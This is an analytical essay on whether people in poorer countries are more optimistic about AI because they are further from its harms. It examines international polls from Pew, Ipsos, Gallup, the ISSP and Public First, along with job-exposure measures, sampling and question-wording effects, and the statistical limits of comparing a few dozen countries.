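# Does Public Optimism About AI Vary With Distance From Its Risks and Harms?

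## What it means to be near to or far from AI's harms

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries whether artificial intelligence (AI) excites or worries them, whether it will do more good than harm, or whether they trust it. "AI optimism" means a favourable answer to any general question like these. People in middle-income countries tend to be more optimistic than people in rich ones, a pattern called the income gradient. In a June 2026 poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), respondents in the United States and Canada were the least optimistic that AI would make society better, and those in Nigeria were the most optimistic, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) also found that concern was especially widespread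 in high-income countries.

This is odd, because people usually avoid products they fear, yet people in rich countries use AI most. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all show a smaller share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries. The polling firm Gallup calls the combination of heavy use and heavy worry the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). Singapore is one exception. It had the largest share of daily users in Gallup's survey and was still among the most hopeful countries, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

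### The distance explanation

People may be more optimistic about AI where it has not yet done much harm. Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, suggested something like this to the Financial Times in March 2026, after leading a study of about 80,000 users of the company's chatbot, Claude. She said lower- and middle-income countries were maybe more optimistic than "higher-income countries that have more AI exposure", as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* suggests this is because, where AI has not visibly entered daily work, losing a job to it "likely feels abstract", especially to people with more immediate money troubles. Huang's team offered this as one possible explanation among several, and warned that Claude users in poorer countries may be unusually keen early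 adopters.

A defender can strengthen the argument by pointing out that AI's benefits and harms reach people by different routes. The benefits come by phone, so a student in Lagos can get a chatbot tutor on the same day as a student in London, and the tutor helps more if the student's school is worse. Harm to work comes through employers, and its possible extent depends on what jobs a country has. Software can take over far more jobs in a country where most people work in offices than in one where most work on farms or at market stalls. People in poorer countries therefore experience AI's benefits first, while people in rich countries experience both benefits and harms, or see their colleagues experience them.

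This version also explains why people who use AI can also worry about it, since the office work that makes AI useful to them also makes them replaceable. The explanation doesn't require anyone to be ignorant or irrational.

The argument assumes that feeling close to a risk can change people's minds about it, and this has some experimental support. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two studies, one on satellites and one on science funding, in which participants worked with an AI system to develop personalised what-if scenarios meant to make distant policy risks feel close. Each standard deviation of felt closeness was associated with a bigger difference in attitudes towards satellites (0.62) than towards science funding (0.41). Political ideology explained almost none of the variation in the control group's attitudes towards satellites, which fits the idea that closeness matters most where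 opinions are not yet firm. Opinions about AI may well be similarly unsettled in many countries. However, neither study was about attitudes to AI, and imagining a vivid scenario is a weak substitute for seeing one's office close.

A person may be far from AI's harms because she is safe from them or because they have not reached her yet. A maize farmer and a call-centre worker in Manila could both be optimistic about AI, and a poll would record the same answer from each. The farmer's work may stay out of reach of language models for a long time, so her optimism could be a sound judgement of her own interests. The call-centre worker may not have seen the layoffs yet, and her optimism could soon prove wrong. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, name India and the Philippines as countries that a large shock to call-centre work would hit disproportionately.

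### Kinds of distance

Researchers can measure nearness in at least six ways, and it matters which one they pick.

The easiest to compare across countries is job exposure: the share of a job's tasks, or of a country's jobs, that AI could perform or change. Murugan and colleagues start from a score for each occupation and then average the scores, weighting each occupation by the number of people in it. For country *i*,

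$$n_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}\, e_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}$$

where *e* is the exposure score of occupation *j* and *c* is the number of people in country *i* who work in it. A country with half its workers in a job that scores 0.5 and half in a job that scores 0.1 gets 0.3. Across 141 countries the results run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and national income per person (on a log scale) accounts for 77% of the variation. The reason is mostly the mix of jobs. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

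Murugan and colleagues suggest that their results may explain why people in richer countries are less optimistic. But exposure measures only potential effects, so a worker with a high score could get a pay rise or lose their job. The method also gives a software engineer in New Delhi the same score as one in San Francisco, and it doesn't account for families who live on someone else's wages. Tajikistan has a modest score of 0.222 based on its own jobs. When the researchers include the money that migrants send home, mostly from Russia, the score rises to 0.300, about the same as Russia's.

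Harm already suffered, such as a lost job, a fraud with a cloned voice, or a wrong decision by an automated system, is presumably closer to what people mean by harm, but it is much harder to count. Murugan and colleagues, citing work by Bharat Chandar, concede that current data cannot support a broad comparison of AI's effects on wages and jobs across countries. Cross-country tests of the distance explanation therefore nearly always use potential harm instead of actual harm.

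People can also be physically near AI. A data centre at the edge of town or a driverless car in the next lane can turn someone against AI even if their job is secure. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, mentions that the public backlash against data centres is a regular topic of conversation in Washington. This kind of nearness depends on where companies build and can differ sharply between neighbouring counties.

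Using AI every day brings people close to the tool but not necessarily to its harms, and the figures on use conflict. Anthropic finds that use of Claude rises strongly with a country's income. But Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria and Egypt use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. Part of the conflict probably comes from who is counted. Employees are a select group in countries where many people farm or trade, and the World Bank's *From predictions to practice* finds that AI use in middle-income countries is concentrated among information-technology workers and teachers. Use also varies among rich countries, from under 30% in Denmark to over 60% in Singapore, according to Microsoft figures cited by the Economics Observatory.

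News can make people feel close to a harm that hasn't happened to anyone near them. Someone who reads every week about layoffs in California may feel closer to them than a Californian who doesn't follow the news. How much people hear about AI also varies by country. Futurism reported that in Pew's 2025 survey, roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

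The last kind of distance is time. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, all among the optimistic countries, more than 80% of respondents said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI. Their optimism therefore doesn't come from thinking that AI's effects are far off, though it could come from thinking that its harms are.

A person can be near to AI's harms by one measure and far from them by another, as two imaginary Kenyans show. One grows maize in the west of the country. AI could do little of her work, she has suffered no harm from it, she has heard little about it, and the nearest driverless car is on another continent. The other is a content moderator in Nairobi, who screens violent and sexual posts for a foreign social media company. Software could do much of his job, and his decisions may be training it. The posts he has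 had to look at have already harmed him. He uses AI every day and knows a great deal about it, but he is as far from any driverless car as the farmer is. If he sends money home to her, she would lose income if software replaced him, which puts her nearer to AI's harms than her own work does.

A pollster would count both the content moderator and the farmer as Kenyan. A national sample of 1,000 people would most likely include no content moderators, so the country's average would reflect the views of people more like the farmer.

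### What the polls measure

Optimism questions ask for an overall judgement, but they differ in what they ask people to judge. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) point out in *Conditional Values* that respondents are judging both technological change and the institutions they expect to govern it. This judgement is separate from their willingness to use a particular product or let a machine make a decision. A bookkeeper can sincerely answer "good for humanity" while expecting to lose her job. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and fear were nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people.

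Pollsters often summarize the answers as net sentiment, the percentage giving a positive answer minus the percentage giving a negative one. If 45% are positive and 30% negative, net sentiment is +15. It is also +15 if 20% are positive, 5% negative and everybody else undecided, so two very different publics can have the same score. The group in the middle can be large. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, the median share who felt equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life was 42%, more than chose either side.

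Survey results also depend on whom pollsters reach. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. An online panel is a pool of volunteers who answer surveys on the internet. In a rich country where nearly everyone is online, a panel may be fairly similar to the public. In a poorer country, panel members are more urban, educated and connected than the general population, so a panel in the Kenyan example would include more moderators and fewer farmers than a representative sample.

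### What the rival explanations predict

Five other explanations compete with distance. They can all be partly true, but each implies something that the others do not.

- Survey method could be manufacturing some of the gap, through online panels and through acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says, which varies between countries. In that case the gap should shrink in probability samples, and people in the "optimistic" countries should also agree more readily with gloomy statements about AI.
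- Knowledge and use may make people comfortable with AI. Optimism should then rise as people learn about AI and work with it, even in jobs that it threatens.
- People may be hopeful because they expect AI to make them or their country richer. Hope should then follow economic prospects, and two equally exposed countries should differ if one is growing and the other is stuck. Young adults in ten African and South Asian countries put the stress on opportunity in a survey that Stuff described.
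- Faith in science may carry over to AI. If so, the same people should be just as hopeful about technologies that threaten nobody's job. Flanders and Nungsari found general optimism about science and technology to be the strongest predictor of favourable views of AI across 24 countries.
- Trust in government may reassure people that someone will keep AI in check. An exposed country with a trusted state should then be calm, which would fit Singapore. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, links high support in India, Singapore and Taiwan to institutional trust as well as to optimism about technology.

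Trust is the hardest of these to interpret. Flanders and Nungsari also describe a "substitution" pathway, in which people welcome AI because they distrust the humans now in charge and would rather deal with a machine. Low trust would then produce optimism too, so researchers have to say in advance which pathway they are testing.

If distance from harm explains optimism, optimism should fall within a country as harm arrives there. Workers in exposed jobs should also be less optimistic than neighbours in safe jobs who have the same income, faith in science and trust in the state. Comparing national averages cannot settle this, because nearly everything that might explain the gap between countries rises or falls with income. Murugan and colleagues faced this problem when they used exposure to predict how much people in each country use AI. Exposure alone predicted use well, but it added almost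 nothing once they accounted for income and the share of white-collar jobs.

Comparing national averages can also lead to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that individuals differ in the same way as their countries' averages. People in rich, well-connected countries worry more about AI on average, yet the Pew Research Center found that people with less education and those who go online less often were particularly likely to be worried.

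That finding is hard to explain by distance, since educated people hold more of the office jobs that AI could do. Evidence on occupations fits the distance explanation better. Among Claude users, Anthropic found more economic concern about AI in the occupations where people already use Claude for more of the work. A defender of the explanation might add that layoffs at one firm can frighten a whole town, including people whose own jobs are safe. If so, comparing neighbours would understate the effect of distance, and following the same places over time would be a better test.

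## What the international surveys find

People in poorer countries look much more hopeful about AI in some international surveys than in others. Much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked.

### What the pollsters asked

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022, and in 2026 it covered 32 countries. The survey asks people whether they agree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", which is listed in the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Separate statements cover excitement and nervousness, so one person can agree with both. The 2026 averages across all the countries were 51% excited and 50% nervous. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Britain, 62% were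 nervous and only 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), which places Britain in an anxious English-speaking group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

The Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and asked 5,023 Americans the same question in June. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Interviewers worked by phone in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, and face to face in nine middle-income countries and Israel. Australians and Americans answered through panels recruited by probability sampling, unlike the volunteer panels that many pollsters use.

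Pew asked again between February and June 2026, surveying more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that the median share who were mainly concerned was 37%. The two medians come from different lists of countries, so the three-point rise isn't good evidence that opinion changed.

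In June 2026, Public First polled over 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that the United States and Canada were among the most pessimistic about AI. It asked whether AI will make society better or worse, rather than how respondents feel about it. According to GZERO Media, respondents' most common fears were losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a long-running collaboration of research institutes, asks about particular uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average across the countries, about 60% were worried that machines, computer programs and AI will take over many human jobs within ten years, 57% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half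 would be uncomfortable having an operation performed by a robot. None of the three questions asks about optimism in the ordinary sense.

Whether a survey finds people mostly positive or negative about AI can depend on the question asked. In Pew's survey of 37 countries, excitement was more common than concern only in Israel, according to TechSpot. Gallup also polled 37 countries, and Chalfant reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them.

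The table below gives Pew's 2025 figures for a dozen countries, next to each country's result in another survey. The "no answer" column is 100% minus the sum of Pew's three answers.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | No answer | Result in another survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 2% | 68% worried about jobs (Bautista and colleagues) |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 1% | Included in the ISSP, but not among its extremes |
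| Australia | 49% | 13% | 0% | In the anxious English-speaking group (Ipsos) |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 5% | Among the most hopeful of 15 (GZERO Media) |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 4% | Near the high end on job worry (Bautista and colleagues) |
| Canada | 45% | 9% | 1% | Among the two most negative of 15 (GZERO Media) |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 2% | 62% nervous, 29% excited (Ipsos) |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 1% | Unusually comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery (Bautista and colleagues) |
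| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 20% | Most hopeful of 15 (GZERO Media) |
| Israel | 21% | 29% | 16% | Excitement ahead again in 2026 (TechSpot) |
| India | 19% | 16% | 26% | Among the most hopeful of 15 (GZERO Media) |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 1% | Unusually comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery (Bautista and colleagues) |

The United States, Canada and Nigeria each rank about the same from one survey to the next, but Brazil is one of the most hopeful countries in Public First's poll and one of the most worried in Pew's. Differences in samples and answer options probably explain part of this gap, but the different questions alone could explain it. A Brazilian may expect AI to improve society and still be more concerned than excited about having it in her daily life.

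### How steep the gradient is

Pew's 2025 survey is good for measuring how optimism about AI varies across countries, because Pew used nationally representative samples in both rich and poorer countries and published the full answers for all 25.

People in the middle-income countries were slightly less worried about AI than people in the high-income ones, but no more enthusiastic. An average of 31.6% were mainly concerned in the nine middle-income countries, compared with 36.4% in the 16 high-income countries. The averages for being mainly excited were nearly the same, at 15.6% and 16.0%.

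Even the difference in concern is partly due to people who didn't answer. They made up about 12% of the sample in the average middle-income country and 3% in the average rich one. India has one of the lowest levels of concern in the survey, but a quarter of Indian respondents gave no answer. Among those who did answer, average concern is 37.4% in rich countries and 35.4% in middle-income ones, a gap of two points instead of nearly five.

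Another way to measure the gradient is to compare the 25 countries' ranking by national income per person with their ranking by the share of people who are mainly concerned. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. With World Bank income figures, the correlation is about 0.3. Because there are so few countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to a little over 0.6, so the data are compatible with either no gradient or a fairly strong one. In the same survey, Pew found a strong correlation, 0.81, between income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI.

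Much of the pessimism about AI in rich countries is concentrated in the English-speaking ones. In the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, an average of 46% of people are mainly concerned. The other 12 high-income countries average 33%, barely more than the middle-income average of 32%. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* similarly reports that people in the four English-speaking countries surveyed were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. However, the comparison between income groups depends on which countries are excluded. If we also leave out Brazil, the middle-income average falls to 29.5%, and the gap grows to about four points.

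It is unclear why English-speaking countries stand out. Their incomes aren't much higher than those of Germany or the Netherlands, so income probably isn't the reason. They share a language with most of the leading American AI companies and the journalists who cover them, and their people can read bad news from one another's countries without translation. This would fit the distance explanation if news coverage makes harms feel closer, but nobody seems to have tested that on these surveys.

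Three rich English-speaking countries and Brazil had the highest shares of people mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2026 results, and the top of the list looks broadly similar to the year before. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), an article from the Russian news agency АПН, gives the shares as 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada. The American figure matches the one in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

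The gap between richer and poorer countries seems wider when pollsters ask about economic harm. The News International reports that people in richer countries generally worry more that AI will widen inequality, and TechSpot notes that far fewer people in poorer countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. This is consistent with the distance explanation, since jobs in rich countries are supposedly more exposed to AI. But "people in poorer countries are more optimistic" is too broad a summary, because most of them are about as ambivalent as everybody else on Pew's general question.

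### How little thirty countries can settle

Suppose a pollster surveys 30 countries and finds a correlation of −0.6 between income and optimism. Most people would call that strong. To see how precisely it pins down the true relationship, statisticians use Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation *r* into a number *z* whose sampling error is easier to handle:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

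Here *z* is −0.693, and with *n* = 30 the standard error is 0.192. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −1.070 and −0.316, which convert back to correlations of −0.79 and −0.31. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that income accounts for, so income might account for over 60% of the differences between countries or less than 10%.

Even that is too generous, because the formula assumes that the countries are independent draws from some larger set. But pollsters choose countries where they have clients or partners, and neighbouring countries resemble each other. If Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States are pessimistic about AI for one shared reason, they are closer to one observation than to four.

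A bigger problem is that income overlaps with other possible causes. Rich countries have older populations, and Pew found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of its 25 countries. Some of the gradient could simply reflect age. Job exposure is harder still to separate, since income accounts for 77% of its variation in Murugan and colleagues' data. When two possible causes overlap that much, a regression that includes both has to rely on the few countries where they come apart, such as rich countries with unusually low exposure. The variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

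$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.77} \approx 4.3$$

If exposure and income overlap to a similar degree among the surveyed countries, data from 30 countries provide roughly as much information about the separate effect of exposure as data from seven would if the two were unrelated. Seven countries are too few to settle the question, and also controlling for age, education and trust in government leaves even less information.

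Finding that exposure adds nothing once income is in the regression doesn't refute the distance explanation, because a real effect of exposure could easily disappear in such a small sample. The raw gradient isn't much support for the explanation either, because rival explanations also predict it.

### Countries that don't fit

The exceptions are more informative than the average, since they are the places where income and opinion come apart.

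South Korea is rich and highly connected, yet only 16% of its people were mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey, the lowest share of any country. This doesn't mean South Koreans are enthusiastic, because 61% chose "equally concerned and excited", the highest share anywhere, and they were among the most pessimistic respondents on Pew's separate question about jobs. Japan shows a milder version of the same pattern, with 28% mainly concerned and 55% equally concerned and excited. A preference for middle options could explain these figures, but that is less likely because Bautista and colleagues also found the Japanese and South Koreans consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery in the ISSP, which asked about something else and used a different scale.

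In 2025, 29% of Israelis were mainly excited about AI, the highest share in the survey, followed by 22% in both Sweden and South Korea. All three are high-income countries. The shares were lower in Kenya (17%) and Indonesia (14%), where one would expect more excitement if optimism came mainly from being far from AI's effects. Israelis were also sharply split by age, with 46% of adults under 35 mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

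Reports of the 2026 results differ on whether Israel is the only country where excitement leads. TechSpot says it is, while АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. South Korea's inclusion would be consistent with the 2025 results, but Bangladesh's would be surprising because АПН puts the excited share there at only 10%.

Brazil is the exception in the other direction. It is a middle-income country, so by the usual account its people should be relaxed about AI, but 48% were mainly concerned in 2025, almost the same as in Australia. Mexico (35%) and Argentina (39%) were also above the median, which fits poorly with Ipsos' finding that Latin Americans are among the more excited publics. Brazilians may be closer to AI's harms than their income suggests, but showing this would require a measure of harm chosen beforehand, because otherwise any worried country could be counted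 as "near" after the fact.

The sharpest reversal is in the ISSP, where the richer country is less worried. About 43% of people in Finland worry that AI and other machines will take over many jobs within ten years, compared with about 82% in the Philippines. The Philippines also had the highest concern of all 29 countries about driverless cars and robotic surgery, so its job figure may owe much to a general wariness of machines taking over, or to a general readiness to give strong answers. Call-centre work could put Filipinos close to the threat to jobs despite their lower incomes, which would fit the distance explanation, but it can't explain their concern about cars and surgery.

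The ISSP provides little evidence about the gradient as a whole, because only three of its 29 members (India, the Philippines and South Africa) are middle-income countries. Fieldwork also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some respondents answered around the time ChatGPT came out and others after three years of news coverage about it.

### Inside Europe

Within Europe, concern about AI seems to be lower in richer countries, the reverse of the pattern across all 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey. An average of 31% were mainly concerned in the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany, the three richest of the ten European countries surveyed, compared with 45% in Italy, Greece and Spain, which are all poorer. The rank correlation between income and concern was about −0.4 across the ten European countries and +0.3 across all 25.

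Hungary, the poorest of the ten countries, doesn't fit the pattern, because its 33% is close to the Dutch figure. With so few countries, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.8 to +0.3, so an ordinary gradient within Europe is still possible. A different question in the ISSP offers some support, with job worry low in Finland and high in Greece, but worry is also near the low end in Lithuania, which is a good deal poorer than Finland.

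A European Commission survey found a similar pattern among individuals, with fear of displacement by AI highest among younger, lower-income and less educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). Inferring one pattern from the other would be the ecological fallacy, but both fit the idea that people fear AI most when they have little to fall back on. A Swede and a Greek may face similar risks from the same software but differ in how easily they expect to find another job. Distance from AI alone doesn't capture that difference, so an explanation that works in Europe needs to count how badly a harm would hurt as well as how likely it is.

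Italy and Greece are rich by world standards, so their high concern strengthens the gradient across all 25 countries. But they are among the poorer countries in their own region, where the gradient reverses. Much the same figures can therefore suggest that richer people worry more or that poorer people do, depending on which countries one compares.

### Countries explain little about individuals

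Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in people's answers to the three ISSP questions (a share called the intraclass correlation). The rest of the variation was between people living in the same country.

To calculate it, they fitted a logistic model with no explanatory variables except the country. One can picture the model as follows. Everyone has some underlying level of worry, and people whose level is above a threshold say they are worried. Each country has its own average level, and individuals scatter around it. If σ² is the variance of the country averages, the intraclass correlation is

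$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 3.29}$$

The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the standard logistic distribution, which the model assumes for variation among individuals. This value is fixed, so only the variation between countries has to be estimated.

National averages can differ greatly even when differences between countries account for only 7% of the variation. Setting ρ to 0.07 and solving for σ² gives 0.25, so the standard deviation between countries is 0.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of worried to unworried people. If 60% of people are worried in a typical country (a log-odds of 0.405), then 71% are worried in a country one standard deviation higher (0.905) and 48% in a country one standard deviation lower. About 95% of countries would fall within two standard deviations, a range from 36% to 80%. With ρ at 0.05, that range is still about 40% to 78%. The actual figures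 for Finland and the Philippines, 43% and 82%, are about what one would expect.

Finland and the Philippines are the two countries named that are furthest apart in the job-worry results, but knowing which of the two someone comes from still leaves much uncertainty about whether they are worried. If we paired a random Finn with a random Filipino, only the Filipino would be worried in 47% of pairs, only the Finn in 8%, and both or neither in 46%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

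Nearly all the ISSP countries are rich, but the share does not appear to be larger when more of the world is included. Nine of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 data are middle-income, and the proportion of people who are mainly concerned ranges from 16% to 50% across the 25. Applying the same formula to the spread of those national figures gives roughly 6%.

The within-country share includes some noise. A person who is unsure may answer differently on different days, and the model counts this as a difference between individuals. If researchers could measure settled opinions, the countries' share would probably be higher. But there are also many real differences within countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of Greeks under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point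 gap between the most and least concerned countries in the survey. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, a gap about as large as the one between Canada and Sweden.

National income therefore explains only a small part of the differences in how people feel about AI. If its correlation with national levels of concern were 0.6, twice what Pew's 2025 figures suggest, it would account for 36% of the variation between countries. If that variation is 6% of the total, national income would account for about 2% of all the differences between people. A government that wants to know which of its citizens are afraid of AI would learn far more from their ages than from its national income.

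## How samples, questions and answer scales shape the results

To produce a figure such as "51% excited", a pollster has to decide whom to contact, what to ask, which answers to offer and what to do about people who don't answer. Any of these decisions can widen the reported gap between a rich country and a poorer one, or create a gap where none exists.

### Who gets asked

Ipsos interviews people mostly through online panels. It says its samples in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, among other countries, are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. It treats its samples in most rich countries as representative of adults under 75. YouGov's samples had similar limits in December 2024, when it asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life. It used urban samples in India and Mexico, and samples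 of people who were already online in Indonesia and Hong Kong. Respondents in India were the most excited.

The Pew Research Center interviews people face to face in India and Nigeria, so it can reach people whom an online panel can't. In its 2025 survey, 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI, and another 19% couldn't or wouldn't say. In Nigeria the figures were 32% and 6%. Very few of these people are likely to belong to an internet survey panel. They tend to be older and have less education, and in many countries more of them are women.

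The error from leaving people out depends on how many are missing and how different they are:

$$\text{error} = (1-c)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{in}} - \bar{y}_{\text{out}})$$

Here *c* is the share of the population that the sample can represent, and the two averages are the views of people inside and outside that share. Pew found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If a 20-point difference also separated the 46% of Indians who have heard at least something about AI from everyone else, an Indian panel that resembled only the 46% would overstate excitement by about 11 points (0.54 × 20). In the United States, where 95% have heard at least something, the same calculation gives an error of one point. A poll could therefore show a ten-point gap between two publics with identical views.

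Using a difference found in Korea to estimate the one in India is a guess, but the direction is probably right, since Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI.

Probability samples have weaknesses too. Pew's American panel has a cumulative response rate of only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Pew weights the sample to match the population on age, education, internet use, volunteering and other traits, but people who agree to take surveys regularly may still be unusual in ways the weighting misses. Volunteer panels can produce larger errors. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) mentions one in which a fifth of American adults younger than 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the same question to its own panel, and only 3% agreed.

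Results from a good sample can also leave out some of the people interviewed. Gallup normally draws probability samples for its international polls, and in 2026 it interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. But some of its results cover only adults who are aware of AI. Chalfant reports that in 25 of the countries, most of these adults expected AI to improve their daily lives. If 60% of Indian adults who are aware of AI expected this, and awareness were as low as Pew found, they would make up only 28% of all Indian adults.

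### Half the world excited, or a sixth of it

About half of Ipsos' respondents are excited about AI, while in Pew's 2025 survey a median of 16% are mainly excited. Most of the difference comes from people with mixed feelings. They can agree with both of Ipsos' statements, while Pew gives them a middle option, which a median of 42% chose.

Suppose that everyone who is mainly excited in Pew's survey would tell Ipsos that AI excites them, and that nobody who is mainly concerned would. To reach Ipsos' 51%, 35 of the 42 points in the middle group would also have to agree. By the same reasoning, the 34% who are mainly concerned would need only another 16 points from the middle group to reach Ipsos' 50% for nervousness. So people with mixed feelings seem readier to call themselves excited than nervous, which could be because Ipsos' panels are keener on technology or because "nervous" is a stronger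 word than "concerned". The calculation is rough, since the surveys cover different countries and medians don't add up exactly.

The result is different in Britain, where Pew found 13% mainly excited, 46% equally concerned and excited, and 39% mainly concerned. Ipsos found 29% excited and 62% nervous. By the same reasoning, about a third of the British middle group would call themselves excited and half would call themselves nervous. People who choose "equally" may therefore be fairly cheerful in one country and fairly anxious in another. Pew's question doesn't separate these groups, so its results may understate real differences between countries.

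Results also depend on which answers a survey offers. In YouGov's survey, 22% described themselves as cautious, 17% as concerned, 16% as optimistic and 7% as excited. Gallup also asked about curiosity, and Folha de S.Paulo's *Sete a cada dez pessoas estão otimistas com IA* (2026) reports that an average of 72% said they felt curious. Its headline says that seven in ten people are optimistic about AI, which suggests that Gallup counts curiosity as a positive feeling. That would help explain why positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, likewise summarises Gallup's results as optimism outweighing concern. But people can be curious about AI without being optimistic about it.

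The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from Roser's comparison of five recent American surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples, so differences between them come mostly from the questions rather than from who answered. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in the middle. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. Net sentiment (positive minus negative) was −43 points in Pew's survey and −21 in Quinnipiac's, where the share with a positive view was almost four times as large. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive.

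Wording changed the size of the result but not its direction, because American opinion is so lopsided. A 22-point swing could change the direction in a country where opinion is more balanced. In Pew's 2025 survey, net sentiment was −4 in Nigeria and −3 in India, so a similar swing would make both countries clearly positive. Differences in wording may explain why Gallup and Pew described global opinion in opposite terms after each polled 37 countries in the same year. Roser's comparison covers only one country, so it can't show whether wording also changes how countries rank.

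### Why Brazil looks both hopeful and worried

Brazil was the fourth most hopeful of the 15 countries in Public First's poll, Zhang and Johnson report in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil se destaca no uso de inteligência artificial, aponta pesquisa* (2026) describes similar results from a survey by Ipsos and Google, in which Brazilians used generative AI more than the global average and were highly confident about its effects. But in Pew's surveys, about half of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI.

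Thirteen of Public First's 15 countries were also in Pew's 2025 survey. Among those 13, Brazil is near the top in Public First's poll but second from last in Pew's, with net sentiment of −38. A general difference between the two pollsters doesn't explain this, because most of the other countries that Zhang and Johnson mention rank similarly in both polls. India and Nigeria have the highest net sentiment in Pew's data as well, and the United States and Canada are near the bottom.

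Respondents' ages may be one reason, because Brazilians' views differ sharply by age. In Pew's survey, 60% of those aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those aged 35 to 49 and 32% of those under 35. Only Greece had a larger age gap. Zhang and Johnson don't mention how Public First found its respondents. If it used a panel in which half the members were under 35 and a fifth were 50 or over, and each age group held the views that Pew found, 44% of the panel would be mainly concerned, instead of Pew's 48%. That difference is far too small to make Brazil one of the most hopeful countries. The panel might also be more educated and connected than Brazilians overall, which could lower the figure by a few more points.

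The rest probably comes from the question, since Public First asked about society and Pew about daily life. For Brazil to have positive net sentiment in Public First's survey, some of the people who are mainly concerned in Pew's must think that AI will make society better. Pew found that 48% of Brazilians are mainly concerned, 37% are equally concerned and excited, and 10% are mainly excited. Even if everyone in the last two groups said "better", they would total 47%, slightly less than the mainly concerned. If the equally concerned and excited split three to one in favour of "better", about one in five of the mainly concerned would also have to say "better".

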